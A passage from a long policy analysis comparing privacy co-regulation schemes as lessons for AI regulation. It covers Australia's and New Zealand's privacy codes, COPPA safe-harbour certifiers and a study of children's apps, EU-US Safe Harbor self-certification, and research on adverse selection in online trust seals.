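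Campaigners in the EU drafting process had much less than this, since they could comment but not join the developers' workshops. The evidence on tripartism comes from partial versions of it. David Weil's *Enforcing OSHA* (1991) found that unionised American workplaces received more and closer safety inspections than non-union ones. Union members can see a missing guard rail for themselves, but an AI campaign group has nobody inside the developer, so it would need a right to information or employees who could talk to it safely. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes an American proposal to put a union representative and a public-interest advocate on AI companies' boards, but nobody has yet introduced it as a bill.

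Published drafts and reasons let outsiders object in time, as campaigners did with the EU drafts. But Jason and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) examined about 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not anyone else. These agencies already had to explain their decisions and respond to significant comments, so publishing drafts and reasons is probably not enough without funding for groups that can supply their own technical evidence.

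A compulsory levy protects a regulator only if the companies paying it cannot switch to another regulator. America's Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the lenders it supervised, and lenders could choose it by changing their charter. The mortgage company Countrywide did so in 2007, and Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. Complaints about Ireland's data regulator raise a similar problem, since companies can choose where in the EU to base themselves.

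The best experiment on this remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose some factories for a different system. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and paid from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of paying auditors from a central pool, but it strongly supports the assignment system that Anthropic proposed in June and left out of its draft bill.

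Limits on officials' moves to the private sector have weaker support, because the prospect of such a job can make officials either stricter or more lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), found that lawyers at the American securities regulator who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Both studies examined officials who were free to make these moves, so they provide less evidence about the effects of a ban.

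EU institutions mostly handle moves between public office and the private sector case by case. MLex's *EU Commission handled antitrust official's move to law firm properly, Ombudsman rules* (2025) reports that the Commission had taken adequate precautions over one senior official. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2026 into the appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as the Commission's AI envoy, after campaign groups raised possible conflicts of interest. A long ban on working for developers would discourage many of the engineers an AI regulator most needs to hire. A regulator would lose less expertise by keeping officials away from decisions about past or prospective employers, but because there are only a dozen large developers, some inspectors could still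 have very few they were allowed to inspect.

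## Australia and New Zealand: privacy codes that replaced or modified the statute

Australia provides the closest real trial of the choice between self-written codes and statutory principles. From December 2001, its privacy law let organisations in much of the private sector follow either general principles in the statute or a code written by their industry and approved by the Privacy Commissioner, a public official. Parliament ended this choice with effect from 2014. New Zealand's codes can also depart from its statute, but a public official issues them. Comparing the two countries helps show which problems come from departing from the statute and which come from letting organisations write the rules.

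### How a code took the statute's place

The Parliament of Australia passed the *Privacy Amendment (Private Sector) Act 2000* to establish "a single comprehensive national scheme" of codes and ten National Privacy Principles. The principles covered matters such as collection, security and people's access to their own records. An organisation had to obey any approved code that bound it, and had to obey the principles only where no code did. Under the Act, a company that broke a principle but followed its code had not interfered with anyone's privacy, so a customer had no grounds for complaint.

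To be approved, a code had to contain all the principles or be "overall" at least equivalent to them, and the public must have had a chance to comment on a draft. A code could bind only organisations that agreed to it, and it had to let them leave, after which the principles applied to them again.

An industry could also set up its own complaints system, with an independent adjudicator who could make the same determinations as the Commissioner. Customers then had to take their complaints to the adjudicator first, though they could ask the Commissioner to review the result. The adjudicator had to summarise every closed complaint in a yearly report.

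The Commissioner had to approve every change to a code, so subscribers could not loosen it by themselves. Only minor changes were exempt from public comment, and the Commissioner could also revoke a code's approval. A developer bound by California's SB 53 faces none of these checks when it rewrites its safety framework, so any weakness in the Australian scheme would probably be worse under a law like California's.

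### What "overall" allowed

Suppose a group of insurers with 500,000 customers drafts a code. The statute lets customers see their files, but the code gives them only a one-page summary. In return, the insurers promise to encrypt every record, which the statute does not require. Encryption cuts the yearly chance of a serious leak from 2% to 1%. A leak would cost each customer A$100 on average, so encryption is worth A$1 a year to each of them, or A$500,000 in total.

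Every year 1,000 customers ask for their files. If they could read the full files, 100 of them would each find a mistake that costs them A$2,000. The summaries omit these mistakes, so the weaker access rule costs customers A$200,000 a year. Customers as a group are still A$300,000 better off, and a Commissioner could reasonably decide that the code is equivalent overall.

One of those 100 customers had her claim refused because a clerk had recorded somebody else's back operation in her file. She gains A$1 worth of security but loses A$2,000. The adjudicator can't order the insurer to show her the file, because the insurer has kept to its code, and the Commissioner would have to apply the same code on review. If she had bought her policy from an insurer outside the code, she could have demanded the file under the statute, yet both insurers would have perfect compliance records.

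The Commissioner's task was harder than the sums, because the Act gave no method for comparing a loss of access with a gain in security. Two Commissioners could therefore weigh the same code and disagree. But the Act also allowed the Commissioner to be cautious and refuse a code that met every condition.

The OAIC's *Revocation of the Biometrics Institute Privacy Code* (2012) states that a code could not lessen an individual's privacy rights, but its next paragraph sets out the "overall" test, which on its wording allowed a code to do so. The Australian Law Reform Commission also assumed that codes could not fall below the principles. If Commissioners applied the test on that assumption, they were stricter than the Act required, and people's rights depended on the Commissioner's discretion.

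At least one real code changed the rules on access. According to Caslon Analytics' *industry codes and practice*, the market research industry's code let people have their information deleted or made anonymous instead of seeing it. The Commissioner considered the code's standards at least equivalent to the principles and sometimes higher, for example in what researchers had to tell participants. This was a milder change than the insurers' summary because the code left the choice to the individual.

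### Four codes in six years

Few industries wanted a code. By April 2008 the Commissioner had approved four, and was considering two more, from casinos and internet companies.

| Code | Approved | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| General insurance | April 2002 | Revoked from 30 April 2006 |
| Queensland clubs | By August 2003 | Still in operation in April 2008 |
| Market and social research | By August 2003 | Still in operation in April 2008; the industry registered a new code under the reformed law in 2014 |
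| Biometrics Institute | July 2006 | Revoked from 17 April 2012 |

The insurance code was the only one with its own complaints system. Caslon Analytics summarises a review that the Insurance Council of Australia commissioned in 2005. Twenty-four organisations had agreed to the code, and its adjudicator had received five complaints since 2002, at a cost of A$65,330 each. The reviewer saw no value in continuing with the code.

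On those figures, total spending was about A$327,000, or roughly A$13,600 per subscriber over three years. An insurer could easily afford that, but almost nobody used the service it was paying for. Insurance News' *Privacy Code revoked* reports that the Insurance Council itself asked for the revocation. The Commissioner, Karen Curtis, said customers would lose no protection because insurers still had to obey the Privacy Act.

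The Commissioner had reported 82 complaints about the insurance industry. The five complaints under the code could mean that subscribers treated their customers well, but equally that customers didn't know the adjudicator existed. Most of the 82 may also have concerned insurers outside the code. Without customer numbers for both groups, the comparison is weak evidence of how either group of insurers behaved.

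The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Approval of the Biometrics Institute Privacy Code* (2006) records that the code, written by an association concerned with technologies such as face and fingerprint recognition, met the overall test. So few members subscribed that in 2012 the Institute too asked for its code to be revoked. Small businesses had an extra reason not to join, because they first had to give up the exemption they normally had from the Privacy Act.

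A likely reason for the low uptake is that codes offered organisations very little. Caslon Analytics quotes the privacy specialist Nigel Waters, who argued that if a code could not set lower standards, its only advantage was the chance to use the industry's own language. Industries also complained to the Commissioner that getting a code approved was complicated and expensive. Most Australian organisations seem to have found the general principles flexible enough, or at least acceptable enough that writing their own code was not justified.

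In 2007 the Commissioner's office told the Law Reform Commission that the code provisions "have not been highly successful in their current form". Codes had not saved the office much work, because it still handled the complaints once the insurance adjudicator had gone. It also expected its work to get harder as the number of codes grew, since staff would have to apply different principles to different complaints.

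In April 2008 four texts applied, the statutory principles and the three remaining codes. If forty industries had written codes, there would have been forty-one texts. A scheme like this becomes harder to enforce consistently as more industries write codes, and Australia avoided the worst of that only because so few did. Even so, the Commissioner's 2005 review of the law, which Privacy Australia's *Getting in on the Act* summarises, found that the private sector provisions worked well on balance but had arguably not produced "a national scheme".

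The record is good evidence that few industries wanted to replace the principles, and reasonable evidence that codes complicated enforcement. It does not show whether organisations with their own codes handled personal data better or worse than others.

### Putting the principles back underneath

The Law Reform Commission wanted one set of principles to apply to everybody at all times. In Recommendation 48-1, it proposed that codes should add to the privacy principles, not replace them. A code could explain how an industry should apply a principle, as long as its obligations were, overall, at least equivalent to those in the principles.

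Recommendation 48-1 kept the word "overall" but removed most of its effect. The old law exempted an insurer that passed the test from the statutory rule on access, whereas the recommendation would keep the insurer bound by that rule. The woman whose file listed the wrong back operation could therefore demand to see the file, whatever the code said about encryption.

Most commenters supported the change. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a legal campaign group, expected it to reduce confusion. Market research associations liked codes that gave their members certainty, and pointed out that an industry could still use one to "raise the bar". The lender GE Money objected that companies might have to follow the principles, a code, government regulations and the Commissioner's guidance all at once. The complaint about cost is fair, but applies mainly to companies whose industry has chosen to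 write a code.

Some industries might still have good reasons to depart from the principles. In *Binding codes*, another part of the same review, the Australian Law Reform Commission proposed that ministers authorise these departures through regulations, which would come before Parliament. Industry could still develop the text, but its own code could no longer displace the statute.

The Law Reform Commission advised against letting the Privacy Commissioner write binding codes because it feared another layer of rules. The charity Anglicare Tasmania had made a strong argument for the power, which was that only an industry could start a code under the old law, and that an industry ignoring the Privacy Act was unlikely to volunteer one.

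Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Enhancing Privacy Protection) Act 2012* overhauled the provisions on codes. The law now matches the first part of Recommendation 48-1, but it also gives the regulator, the OAIC, the power that the Law Reform Commission had opposed. The OAIC can approve a code that organisations have drafted, ask them to draft one, or write one itself. No code can lessen anyone's rights under the Privacy Act, and Parliament can disallow a code, a power it did not have over those approved before 2014. A breach of a registered code counts as an interference with privacy.

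Codes have remained rare. The OAIC's register lists three, for government agencies, credit reporting, and market and social research. The Act requires the credit reporting code, so market research is the only industry on the register that chose to have one. This makes it less likely that the old "overall" test deterred industries. The effort of writing a code and the small advantage of having one are better explanations.

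The credit reporting code also provides some evidence of how quickly codes adapt. It went through nine versions between March 2014 and March 2025. The first change, which extended a grace period from five days to fourteen, took effect on 3 April 2014, three days after the date on the industry association's application. Larger changes took longer. An application from December 2023 led to a new version in October 2024. The statute stayed in force throughout, so an industry does not need to be exempt from the statutory principles to update the details of its code.

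### Departures that a public official makes

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner has been able to issue codes since the Privacy Act of 1993. A code may be stricter or looser than the statutory principles. It becomes part of the law and binds every organisation in the class it covers, including those that don't want it. The Commissioner may start a code without being asked, or an industry body may apply for one.

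By June 2003 there were codes for health information, telecommunications and a single company, the computer services firm EDS. The process could be slow. Caslon Analytics records that the credit industry submitted two drafts in 1996–97, one for credit reporting agencies alone and one that also covered lenders. The Commissioner did not consult the public on a single combined code until mid-2001. People still had protection during the delay because the industry had to follow the principles as they stood.

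New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner also updates the codes when the statute changes. When Parliament passed a new Privacy Act in 2020, the Commissioner planned to revoke and replace all six codes then in force because the statutory principles had changed, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Revocation and replacement of the Codes of Practice under the Privacy Act*.

The *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025*, which came into force on 3 November 2025, makes the law stricter for automated systems that recognise or analyse people by features such as their faces or voices. Before using such a system, an organisation must satisfy itself that the system will work for its purpose and that the benefits are in proportion to the privacy risks. It must also adopt safeguards. The code restricts some of the most intrusive uses, including attempts to infer people's emotions. Organisations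 that already used biometrics had until August 2026 to comply.

If two supermarket chains both want to scan shoppers' faces for known thieves, the New Zealand code subects them to the same tests. In Australia in 2006, one chain could have joined the Biometrics Institute's code while the other stayed under the general principles. Both countries were dealing with much the same subject and had a similar need for specific rules, but the New Zealand code did not depend on organisations choosing to join.

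The Commissioner has also loosened the principles. A code for national emergencies lets organisations share personal information more freely than usual, for instance to trace people missing after an earthquake. The code makes lawful some conduct that would normally break a principle. But it applies to everybody in the same emergency, and the official who decides on it does not profit from the data.

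| | The code may depart from the principles | The code can only add to them |
|---|---|---|
| **An industry writes the code** | Australia, 2001–2014 | Australia since 2014, as in market research |
| **A public official issues the code** | New Zealand | Australia since 2014, where the regulator writes its own |

The comparison suggests that codes can depart from the statute without causing the fragmentation that worried Australia's Commissioner. New Zealand's codes set different rules for different sectors, so staff there also have to apply more than one text. But competitors within a sector face the same rule because none can opt out. In Australia, competitors came under different rules because each could choose whether to join a code.

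New Zealand's approach relies heavily on one official's judgement. A Commissioner who gave in to industry could loosen a principle for a whole sector, whereas a weak Australian code affected only its subscribers. New Zealand's statute limits the damage by forbidding codes to reduce people's rights of access and correction, so its Commissioner could not have approved the insurers' exchange of access for encryption. As in Australia, the existence of codes is not evidence of how well organisations follow them.

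### A second attempt at two sets of rules

In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, published an interim report proposing an alternative way to comply with the Privacy Act (Dawson, 2025, *Fresh perspective on privacy and AI law reform*). A company could either follow the existing rules or meet a broader test based on outcomes. One version of that test would have required it to act in the best interests of the people whose data it held.

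The argument for the change was that existing rules are expensive and often protect nobody. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report of the same inquiry, estimates that 10,000 larger firms spend about A$2 billion a year on privacy compliance, or A$200,000 each on average. Some of that money pays for privacy policies, which average 6,876 words. Australian consumers would need nearly 46 hours a month to read every policy they encountered. Companies can therefore comply by publishing a policy and having users click to consent, without treating anyone's data with more care.

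The new pathway differed from the old code scheme in that the statute would have set the outcome and left only the method to the company. But like the old scheme, it would have let competitors choose between two sets of obligations. It also lacked some of the old safeguards. Under the old scheme, the Commissioner approved each code in advance and listed it on a public register. The OAIC objected that the new pathway would let companies "single-handedly determine their own processes".

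The regulator's most practical objection was that if companies on the alternative pathway no longer had to publish privacy policies, it would be hard to tell them apart from companies that were ignoring the law. Suppose that 50 firms out of 1,000 break the law and publish no policy. At present, every firm without a policy is an offender. If 200 honest firms then take the new pathway and drop their policies, an inspector has to investigate five firms without a policy, on average, to find one offender.

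The OAIC also expected uneven use of the pathway, because a large company can pay lawyers to explain why its practices serve its customers' interests, but a new competitor may not be able to. The meaning of "best interest" would also remain unclear for some time. A similar duty in financial services did not reach the courts for three years. Financial advisers at least assess each client individually, while a digital platform may hold data on millions of people it knows little about.

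The OAIC's own evidence shows that large companies' skill at defending themselves is a problem under statutory principles too. Australian law already limits organisations to collecting what is "reasonably necessary" for their activities. The OAIC says that in practice they decide for themselves what that means and are "vastly over-collecting data", including birth dates, locations and copies of identity documents that they don't need, and that some keep information for decades after a customer has left. The regulator was arguing for a tougher law and gave no figures on how common this is. But if its description is right, Australia's statutory principle on collection has often worked like the chatbot company's keep-everything code, because the regulator has seldom overruled organisations' own reading of "necessary".

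### From two pathways to one duty

The Productivity Commission received 728 submissions after its interim report, and in December 2025 it abandoned the alternative pathway. It accepted that several ways to comply could add complexity and "make compliance and enforcement difficult". The Privacy Commissioner's office had made much the same complaint about codes eighteen years earlier.

In its bolder replacement proposal, the Productivity Commission recommended a single duty, binding on every organisation under the Act, to handle personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". Courts and the regulator would consider whether the handling was necessary, proportionate and transparent. The duty would replace the thirteen existing Australian Privacy Principles, with a suggested transition of three years. Industry codes would remain as aids to applying it. One of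 the Commission's models was workplace safety law, under which a business that follows an official code will often count as compliant, and one that uses another method must achieve an equivalent or higher standard.

This removed the choice between two rulebooks but made the remaining one much vaguer, with the usual drawbacks of general standards. The law firm Mallesons objected in *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies* that companies would lose years of rulings on what the existing principles mean and would have to rebuild their compliance systems. It said the regulator might reissue something like the old principles as guidance. In that case the detail would return without a vote in Parliament, and the regulator could change it more easily than a statute.

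The OAIC also favoured a fair and reasonable test, but wanted to add it to the existing principles on collection, use and disclosure. That would keep the rulings and the privacy policies while giving the regulator stronger grounds to challenge a company that collects too much. The Productivity Commission opposed this version because it would add a requirement without removing any. By then both sides accepted one standard for everybody and disagreed about how much detail the statute should contain.

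The government took a middle course in its draft *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026*, which it released for consultation on 31 August 2026. In *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), the Attorney-General's Department promises that a fair and reasonable test will stop companies from collecting more information than they need. According to Mondaq's *The Draft Tranche 2 Privacy Act Reforms*, the test would replace most of the requirements in three of the thirteen principles (collection, unsolicited information, and use and disclosure). The others would remain, some with amendments.

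The draft lists what organisations must consider, including people's reasonable expectations, whether the organisation collects as little data as possible, and the effect on the individual. It also contains a right to have data erased, which the Productivity Commission had advised against. Mondaq's *Australia’s Privacy Act Reforms* describes that right as aimed at large digital platforms.

Submissions closed on 18 September 2026. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* consultation page describes the bill as still under consideration, and in September the government had not introduced it to Parliament. If it passes in this form, a chatbot company in Australia that wants to keep every conversation will have to justify this under the same test as its competitors, and a user of a large platform may be able to demand deletion without waiting for the regulator to act.

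## Certified self-regulation in the United States: children's apps and European data

Australia's experience doesn't show whether companies that follow a privacy code treat people's data better than companies that don't. There is more evidence from the United States, where outsiders have tested companies that claimed to meet approved privacy rules. American industry bodies write guidelines to protect children and check that their members follow them. For data about Europeans, governments agreed on the principles and companies declared that they complied.

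### A certifier between the company and the regulator

COPPA, the American children's privacy law, covers commercial websites and apps for children under 13. With some exceptions, operators must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. They can answer directly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or join a safe harbour programme.

Under the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), an industry group that wants to run a programme submits its own guidelines to the FTC, which invites public comment and has 180 days to decide. The group must compare each main provision of the rule with the matching guideline. This is close to a point-by-point equivalence test, so an applicant would struggle to offset weaker parental consent with better encryption, a trade-off that Australia's old "overall" test might have allowed.

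The programme then certifies members and reviews them every year. If it finds that a member has broken the guidelines, it can choose from a wide range of penalties, including publishing the action it takes, compensating consumers and referring persistent offenders to the FTC.

*What is a COPPA Safe Harbor and why work with one*, a page for potential customers by the certifier PRIVO, says that members mostly face the programme's own review instead of formal FTC investigations and fines. The FTC can still act against a member, but it considers the company's history in the programme and whether the company has fixed the problem.

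In principle, certified children's services should protect privacy at least as well as the law requires. Whether they do depends on the annual review, and members pay the certifier that reviews them.

### Testing 5,855 children's apps

Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 popular free Android apps. All belonged to a Google programme for children's apps, and their developers had promised to obey COPPA.

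The researchers modified the phones' operating system to record whenever an app read protected information, such as the phone's location. A second tool captured what the app sent over the internet and decrypted most of the encrypted traffic. A program then tapped and swiped at random for ten minutes. Random taps cannot give verifiable parental consent, so any app that sent the phone's location during the test did so without that consent.

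The method misses some violations. In a trial on 401 apps, the program missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found, though the human missed 9% of the screens the program found. The program rarely got past login pages or puzzles meant for parents. The number of apps sending personal data was therefore probably higher than the researchers observed.

The researchers estimated that roughly 57% of the apps were potentially violating COPPA. They also found 237 apps certified under the safe harbour programmes and compared them with the full set.

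| What the app did | All 5,855 apps | 237 certified apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact data without consent | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Sent an email address | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Collected the address or name of the Wi-Fi router, which can reveal location | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| Sent identifiers to companies whose terms ban their software from children's apps | 18.8% | 32.9% |
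| Sent personal data unencrypted | 40.0% | about 32% |

Among the certified apps, 65.8% also sent *persistent identifiers*, numbers that let companies recognise the same phone over time and across apps. This may be legal, because COPPA allows an app to use such numbers without consent for its internal operations, but not to build a profile of a child for advertising. The researchers could see who received the identifiers, but not what the recipients did with them.

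Certified apps did worse than other apps on some measures and slightly better on encryption. Reyes and colleagues concluded that certified apps' privacy practices were not appreciably better, and might be worse.

### How much the comparison can bear

These were potential violations. COPPA has exemptions that an automated test can't assess, and the researchers did not claim to have shown that any company broke the law.

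The sample of certified apps may also have been unrepresentative. Only two of the seven certifiers published lists of their members, so the researchers searched the web for companies that displayed a seal or mentioned certification in a privacy policy. Companies that advertise their certification may differ from certified companies that don't. They may also have different business models from the average developer of children's apps and share data with more advertising partners.

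The results varied greatly between certifiers. One of the 66 apps certified by the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) sent location or contact data, as did one of the 43 certified by the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), four of the 42 certified by kidSAFE, seven of the 57 certified by PRIVO and ten of the 24 certified by TRUSTe. Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate for certified apps falls from 10.1% to 6.6%, not far above the 4.8% for all apps.

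Those 24 TRUSTe apps came from seven companies, so one careless developer could account for much of the result. Likewise, one developer, Tiny Lab, made 81 of the 184 apps in the full set that sent GPS coordinates.

The study is therefore weak evidence that certification makes privacy worse, but much better evidence that certification did not ensure compliance with COPPA. A certifier promises that each of its members meets the statutory standard, so the 24 certified apps that sent location or contact data need explaining even if uncertified apps were just as bad. The samples are small, but the differences between certifiers also suggest that approving all their guidelines under the same rule did not produce consistent compliance.

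### Other companies' software

Many of the potential violations came from other companies' ready-made code, which app developers often add to show advertisements or measure how people use an app. This code may collect personal data by default. Some suppliers offer a setting for children's apps, but the developer has to switch it on.

Facebook's software included such a setting. Of the 1,280 children's apps that used the software, 836 never sent the setting, 342 were marked as not covered by COPPA, only 75 were consistently marked as covered, and the other 27 were inconsistent. One developer marked one of its princess games as covered and another as not covered.

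Reyes and colleagues suspected that many violations were unintentional. An app may choose among advertising companies while running, so its developer might not know who will receive the data. But developers had a financial reason not to check closely, because advertisements based on a child's behaviour earn more than those based only on the app's subject.

A larger fine can deter a breach that the developer doesn't know about only by giving the developer a reason to test its own app. An expert certifier should be useful for finding such breaches, and checking was quick. The researchers could test about 1,000 apps a day on eight phones, so they could have run all 237 certified apps in about six hours.

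TRUSTe settled allegations by New York's attorney general that it had failed to verify properly that customers' children's websites were free of third-party tracking software, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement with the New York Attorney General* (2017). The company, by then renamed TrustArc, wrote in *A Children's Privacy Certification Program for Protecting Kids' Privacy* that it had introduced new processes to help customers understand the tracking on their sites. Only about 20 of its more than 1,000 customers used its children's certification.

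### The certifiers' defence

Certifiers argue that they help companies follow a complicated law and often exceed its requirements. *Foghorn Whistle Blows*, by CARU's parent organisation, BBB National Programs, describes the safe harbour as a flexible model that Congress chose, and independent self-regulation as a "robust oversight mechanism". CARU's result in the app study, one leak among 66 apps, offers some support for this.

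The ESRB told the FTC that certifiers should not hold members to a standard of "perfection". It argued that some breaches are technical accidents that companies fix quickly, and that companies might avoid joining if certifiers had to disclose every correction. This is a reasonable objection to punishing every mistake, but it does not explain why apps still sent data without consent after certifiers had reviewed them.

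kidSAFE made a more damaging point in the same consultation. It objected that a comprehensive review of members' information security would exceed the certifiers' competence and force them to raise their fees. But COPPA had always required operators to keep children's data secure, and the law already treated certified members as complying with that requirement. If a certifier could not assess security, members were receiving legal credit for something nobody had properly checked.

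The FTC noted that another certifier already reviewed security and that small operators' systems should be cheaper to assess. It made the requirement to review security explicit for all certifiers.

### Common principles that companies certified themselves

The Safe Harbor agreement reversed this division of labour. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately, and the United States had no general privacy statute. In 2000 the US government and the European Commission agreed on seven principles, including notice, security and access. American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they promised to follow these principles.

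Companies could not write weaker principles for themselves, but they certified their own compliance to the Department of Commerce, which published a list of members. Each company had to renew its certification every year and name an independent body to resolve complaints. If a company broke its promise to follow the principles, the FTC could accuse it of deceiving consumers.

The consultancy Galexia checked the entire list on 17 October 2008. Its report, *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), started with 1,597 entries and removed companies in stages.

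| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or test entry, or no European personal data | 26 | 1,571 |
| Certification no longer current | 462 | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy unreachable, or no mention of Safe Harbor in it | 184 | 925 |
| No information in the policy about the body that would hear complaints | 279 | 646 |
| Complaints body too expensive, in Galexia's view | 107 | 539 |
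| Complaints body or privacy programme had closed, or the company was not a member | 34 | 505 |
| Policy available only with a password or on request | 151 | 354 |
| Unauthorised seal or misleading claim of official certification | 6 | 348 |

Of the 1,109 companies that were current members, 348 (31%) passed Galexia's test. The test covered only the seventh principle, on enforcement, which includes giving people a way to complain. It did not examine how companies collected, used or protected data. Only 54 of the 348 had extended their promise to all categories of personal data. Another 41 had limited it to data about staff.

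Some of Galexia's decisions were debatable. A company might have had a good reason to restrict a policy about staff records to its staff, and an expensive complaints body may be better than none. If we restore all 258 companies that Galexia removed for those two reasons, at most 606 of the 1,109 current members (55%) pass. The rest failed checks that anyone could make with a web browser.

The principles gave every member the same obligations, but that was clearly not enough. The Department of Commerce did not reliably check even whether members were up to date, and its list still showed 133 companies as current after their renewal dates had passed.

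Safe Harbor is strong evidence against letting companies certify their own compliance without inspection. Its members did not write the principles, so it is poor evidence against letting companies write their own codes. It is also a reason for caution about the children's apps, where the certifiers may have failed as inspectors even if their guidelines were good.

### The FTC steps in

The FTC began to pursue companies for false claims about Safe Harbor in 2009. That October it settled with six companies it accused of claiming membership after their certifications had lapsed. In January 2014 it settled similar allegations with twelve more. These cases were easy to prove because the FTC only had to compare a company's website with the government's list.

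The FTC also brought a few cases about companies' conduct. In 2011 it accused Google of breaking the principles on notice and choice by using Gmail users' information to launch Buzz, a social network. The case showed that the FTC could enforce the substance of the principles when it investigated a company closely.

The FTC brought only six cases in the year after Galexia's count, compared with 462 lapsed certifications, although some of those companies had probably stopped claiming to be members. The FTC also generally could not fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so most of the settlements only required companies not to make false claims again. A company that expected only a warning had little financial reason to check its renewal date.

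### Two annulments and a third agreement

The European Court of Justice annulled Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the grounds were that American surveillance did not meet EU standards on privacy and on people's ability to seek redress. Companies' neglect of their policies was not a ground for either ruling. In the 2015 judgment, the court accepted that a country could use self-certification as long as it had effective ways to detect and punish breaches.

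The third agreement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, still relies on self-certification. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that more than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but the French politician Philippe Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by late November 2026.

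His case concerns surveillance and the independence of the American body that hears complaints about it. Scott (2026), in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, adds that the limits on surveillance come from a presidential order rather than a statute, so a president could change them without asking Congress.

A separate problem arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress had allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held that the FTC exercises executive power and that the president must be able to control it, including by dismissing commissioners.

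The European Commission had cited the old protection when it approved the framework. Anu Talus chairs the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators. In a letter to the Commission, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026) asked it to assess closely whether the ruling affects that approval. In *US Supreme Court just blew EU-US data transfers*, the campaign group noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and calls for an orderly withdrawal. Its honorary chair, Max Schrems, brought the cases that ended both earlier agreements.

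US and European officials disagree with noyb. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. He added that complaints go first to the company, then to an independent complaints body and possibly to arbitration, so few should reach the FTC. The Commission's representative broadly shared his confidence but said its assessment was ongoing.

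Greenstein is right that the ruling left the FTC's powers intact, but commissioners may hesitate to use them against a company the president favours if the president can dismiss them. The earlier steps also depend partly on the FTC, because a company has less reason to cooperate with a private complaints body if it doubts that anyone will act when it refuses.

Despite the ruling, the framework remains in force unless the Commission repeals it or the Court of Justice annuls it. The ruling could also affect children's privacy, because the FTC approves the certifiers and takes action when they fail.

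### Which companies buy a privacy seal

TRUSTe certified children's services but also sold general privacy seals to websites, and some Safe Harbor members named it as their complaints body. Galexia found 29 entries that named TRUSTe without being current members of its scheme. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

Seals can suffer from *adverse selection*, in which the worst performers may be the keenest to join. Lenox identified this problem in industry programmes such as Responsible Care. A dubious website has more reason to want a seal than a well-known company that customers already trust. If the certifier rejects few applicants, the sites that carry the seal may be worse than average.

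Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives a simple condition for a seal to be informative:

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy)

A seal should increase a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Otherwise, the seal should leave that trust unchanged or reduce it.

Edelman tested this on about half a million popular websites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up for emails, downloaded programs and looked for spam and spyware. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

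The difference persisted when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and whether their addresses ended in .com or .org. A smaller difference remained among sites that offered downloads or email forms and so had more ways to fail the tests.

The quality of TRUSTe's membership also seems to have declined as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 later counted as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman had to judge earlier members by their later conduct, so the comparison assumes that trustworthy sites remained trustworthy.

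He attributed this to TRUSTe earning fees from the sites it certified and relying heavily on their own assessments. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained. New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold 7.2 million users' details, despite a privacy policy that promised not to.

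A rival seal from BBBOnLine, which examined applicants in more detail, did better, with only three untrustworthy sites out of 287 (about 1%). Three sites are too few to establish that the seal was informative, and the advantage disappeared among sites with downloads or email forms. Detailed examination was also slow. BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 certificates and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants, so TRUSTe's cheaper method lasted longer in the market.

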